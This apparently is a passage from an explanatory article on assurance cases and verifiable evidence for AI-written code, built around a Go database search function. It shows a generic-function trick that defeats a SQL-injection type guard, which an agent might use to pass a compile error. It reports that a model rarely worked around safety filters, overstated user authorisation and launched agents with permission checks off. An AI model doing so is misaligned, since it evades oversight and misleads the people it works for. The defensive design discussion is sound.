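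An assurance case ties such pieces together in a written argument that starts from a claim about a system, divides it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence. Industries such as offshore oil and railways have long used this form of argument, called a safety case, to persuade regulators. For the search function, the top claim might be that no user can read another user's records through it. This would depend on three smaller claims: that input never becomes part of a query, that every query restricts results by owner, and that the server has correctly identified the user. Each needs different evidence, and an assessor can see at once if any claim lacks it.

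A confident author can write a bad assurance case. After an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard, an official review found that its safety case had become a paperwork exercise. The people who wrote it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. Language models easily write plausible arguments, so an assurance case written by a model is only as good as the evidence that someone else can check.

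### An evidence package for the search function

A coding agent could deliver its program with a package of such evidence. Here is one for the Go version of `find_records`, assuming that the records sit in a MySQL database:

| Item | Entry for `findRecords` | How the recipient checks it | What still needs trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and settings | Go version, build options, database connection settings | Rebuild and compare the files byte for byte | The Go compiler and runtime |
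| Escape hatches | One call to the raw database, inside `safesql` | List every package's imports | The reason given for the exception |
| Safe libraries | `safesql` and a MySQL driver, with versions and fingerprints | Compare fingerprints with those of the reviewed versions | The review of each library |
| Specification | Exactly the user's own records with the given title; author and approver named | The approver reads it and judges examples | That it matches what users need |
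| Proof | The type check on the query | Compile the program | The type's design |
| Assumptions | The server has verified `user`; the database compares text exactly | Read the login code and the database settings | Assumptions nobody listed |
| Tests | Ana cannot retrieve Bob's records; injection strings find nothing | Run them again | Inputs nobody tried |

Most rows look routine, but working through them for this one function exposes problems that a glance at the code would miss.

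The simplest build check for escape hatches would reject any file outside `safesql` that imports Go's database package. But `findRecords` returns a value of type `*sql.Rows`, so its file has to import that package, and the check would reject the safe version. To fix this, `safesql` can export the result type under its own name, so that application code doesn't need the import.

An import check still would not be enough, because the private type `literal` has a gap. Go lets programmers write generic functions, in which the compiler works out a type from the way the function is used:

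```go
func launder[T ~string](f func(T) safesql.TrustedSqlString, s string) safesql.TrustedSqlString {
	return f(T(s))
}
```

The call `launder(safesql.New, query)` compiles. The compiler infers that `T` is the private type, so the function can convert the user's text to that type and pass it to `New` without the programmer ever naming the type. This reintroduces injection without any forbidden import. An agent might use this function, like Kern's character-by-character function, to get past the compile error.

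A small analyser can close this gap by requiring every mention of `New` or `Append` to be a direct call with a fixed piece of text, which rules out passing `New` to another function. It would not catch the character-by-character version, because each call in that function uses a fixed letter. To catch that version, the recipient needs a reviewer or a rule about how queries may be assembled.

The settings row matters because a setting in the driver, the library that carries queries to the database, can change what a program's safety depends on. A widely used MySQL driver for Go has an option, off by default, that saves a round trip to the server by escaping the user's values and inserting them into the query text. With the option on, the program's source code looks the same, but its safety depends on the driver's escaping instead of on the separation of command and data. A recipient who checked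 only the source would miss this.

The proof row is shorter than the successes with Dafny and Lean might suggest. A model could write the function in Dafny and prove its one-line contract, but MySQL does the searching, and Dafny can't verify MySQL's behavior. The proof would have to assume that the query returns exactly the records whose owner and title match. That assumption is nearly the same as the contract, so the proof would add almost nothing.

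The assumption may also be false. With its default settings, MySQL ignores case and accents when it compares text, so it treats `ana`, `Ana` and `aná` as the same owner. If the login system lets three people register those names, each can see the others' records, even though the proof is valid. If the assumption is written down, a reviewer can question it and check it by testing two such accounts.

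For this function, the best package combines a type check against injection with an ordinary test of the owner rule. The recipient can check the test by deleting `owner = ?` from the query and confirming that the test fails. A proof would be much more useful for a function that does its own calculation, such as working out a refund.

### Who checks, and what remains the model's word

If the recipient reruns these checks, none of them requires trusting the model. A build service can compile the code, list the imports, compare the fingerprints, recheck any proof and rerun the tests. As with an allowlist, the people who run the service have to keep its configuration and the statement to be proved somewhere the agent cannot edit them.

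The reasons given for escape hatches are harder to check. An agent may write that an unsafe block is necessary because a C library owns the memory, and this may be true, as it was in the Bun port. A second model can look for errors in the explanation, but the compiler cannot verify it, so a person who knows the library should review it if the program is important.

The agent's account of its own work deserves the least weight, including any statement that it ran the tests, considered safer designs or got permission for an exception. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to falsely claim that it completed a task. But in internal use, the company caught rare cases in which the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it started further agents with their permission checks switched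 off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs that Anthropic monitored.

One in 10,000 is a low rate, but it matters for the specification row. If an agent could fill in the name of the person who approved the contract, an overstated authorisation would look the same as a real one. The approver should therefore sign the specification with a key that the agent does not hold. The build service can then reject any program whose specification has changed since it was signed, without relying on the agent's explanation.
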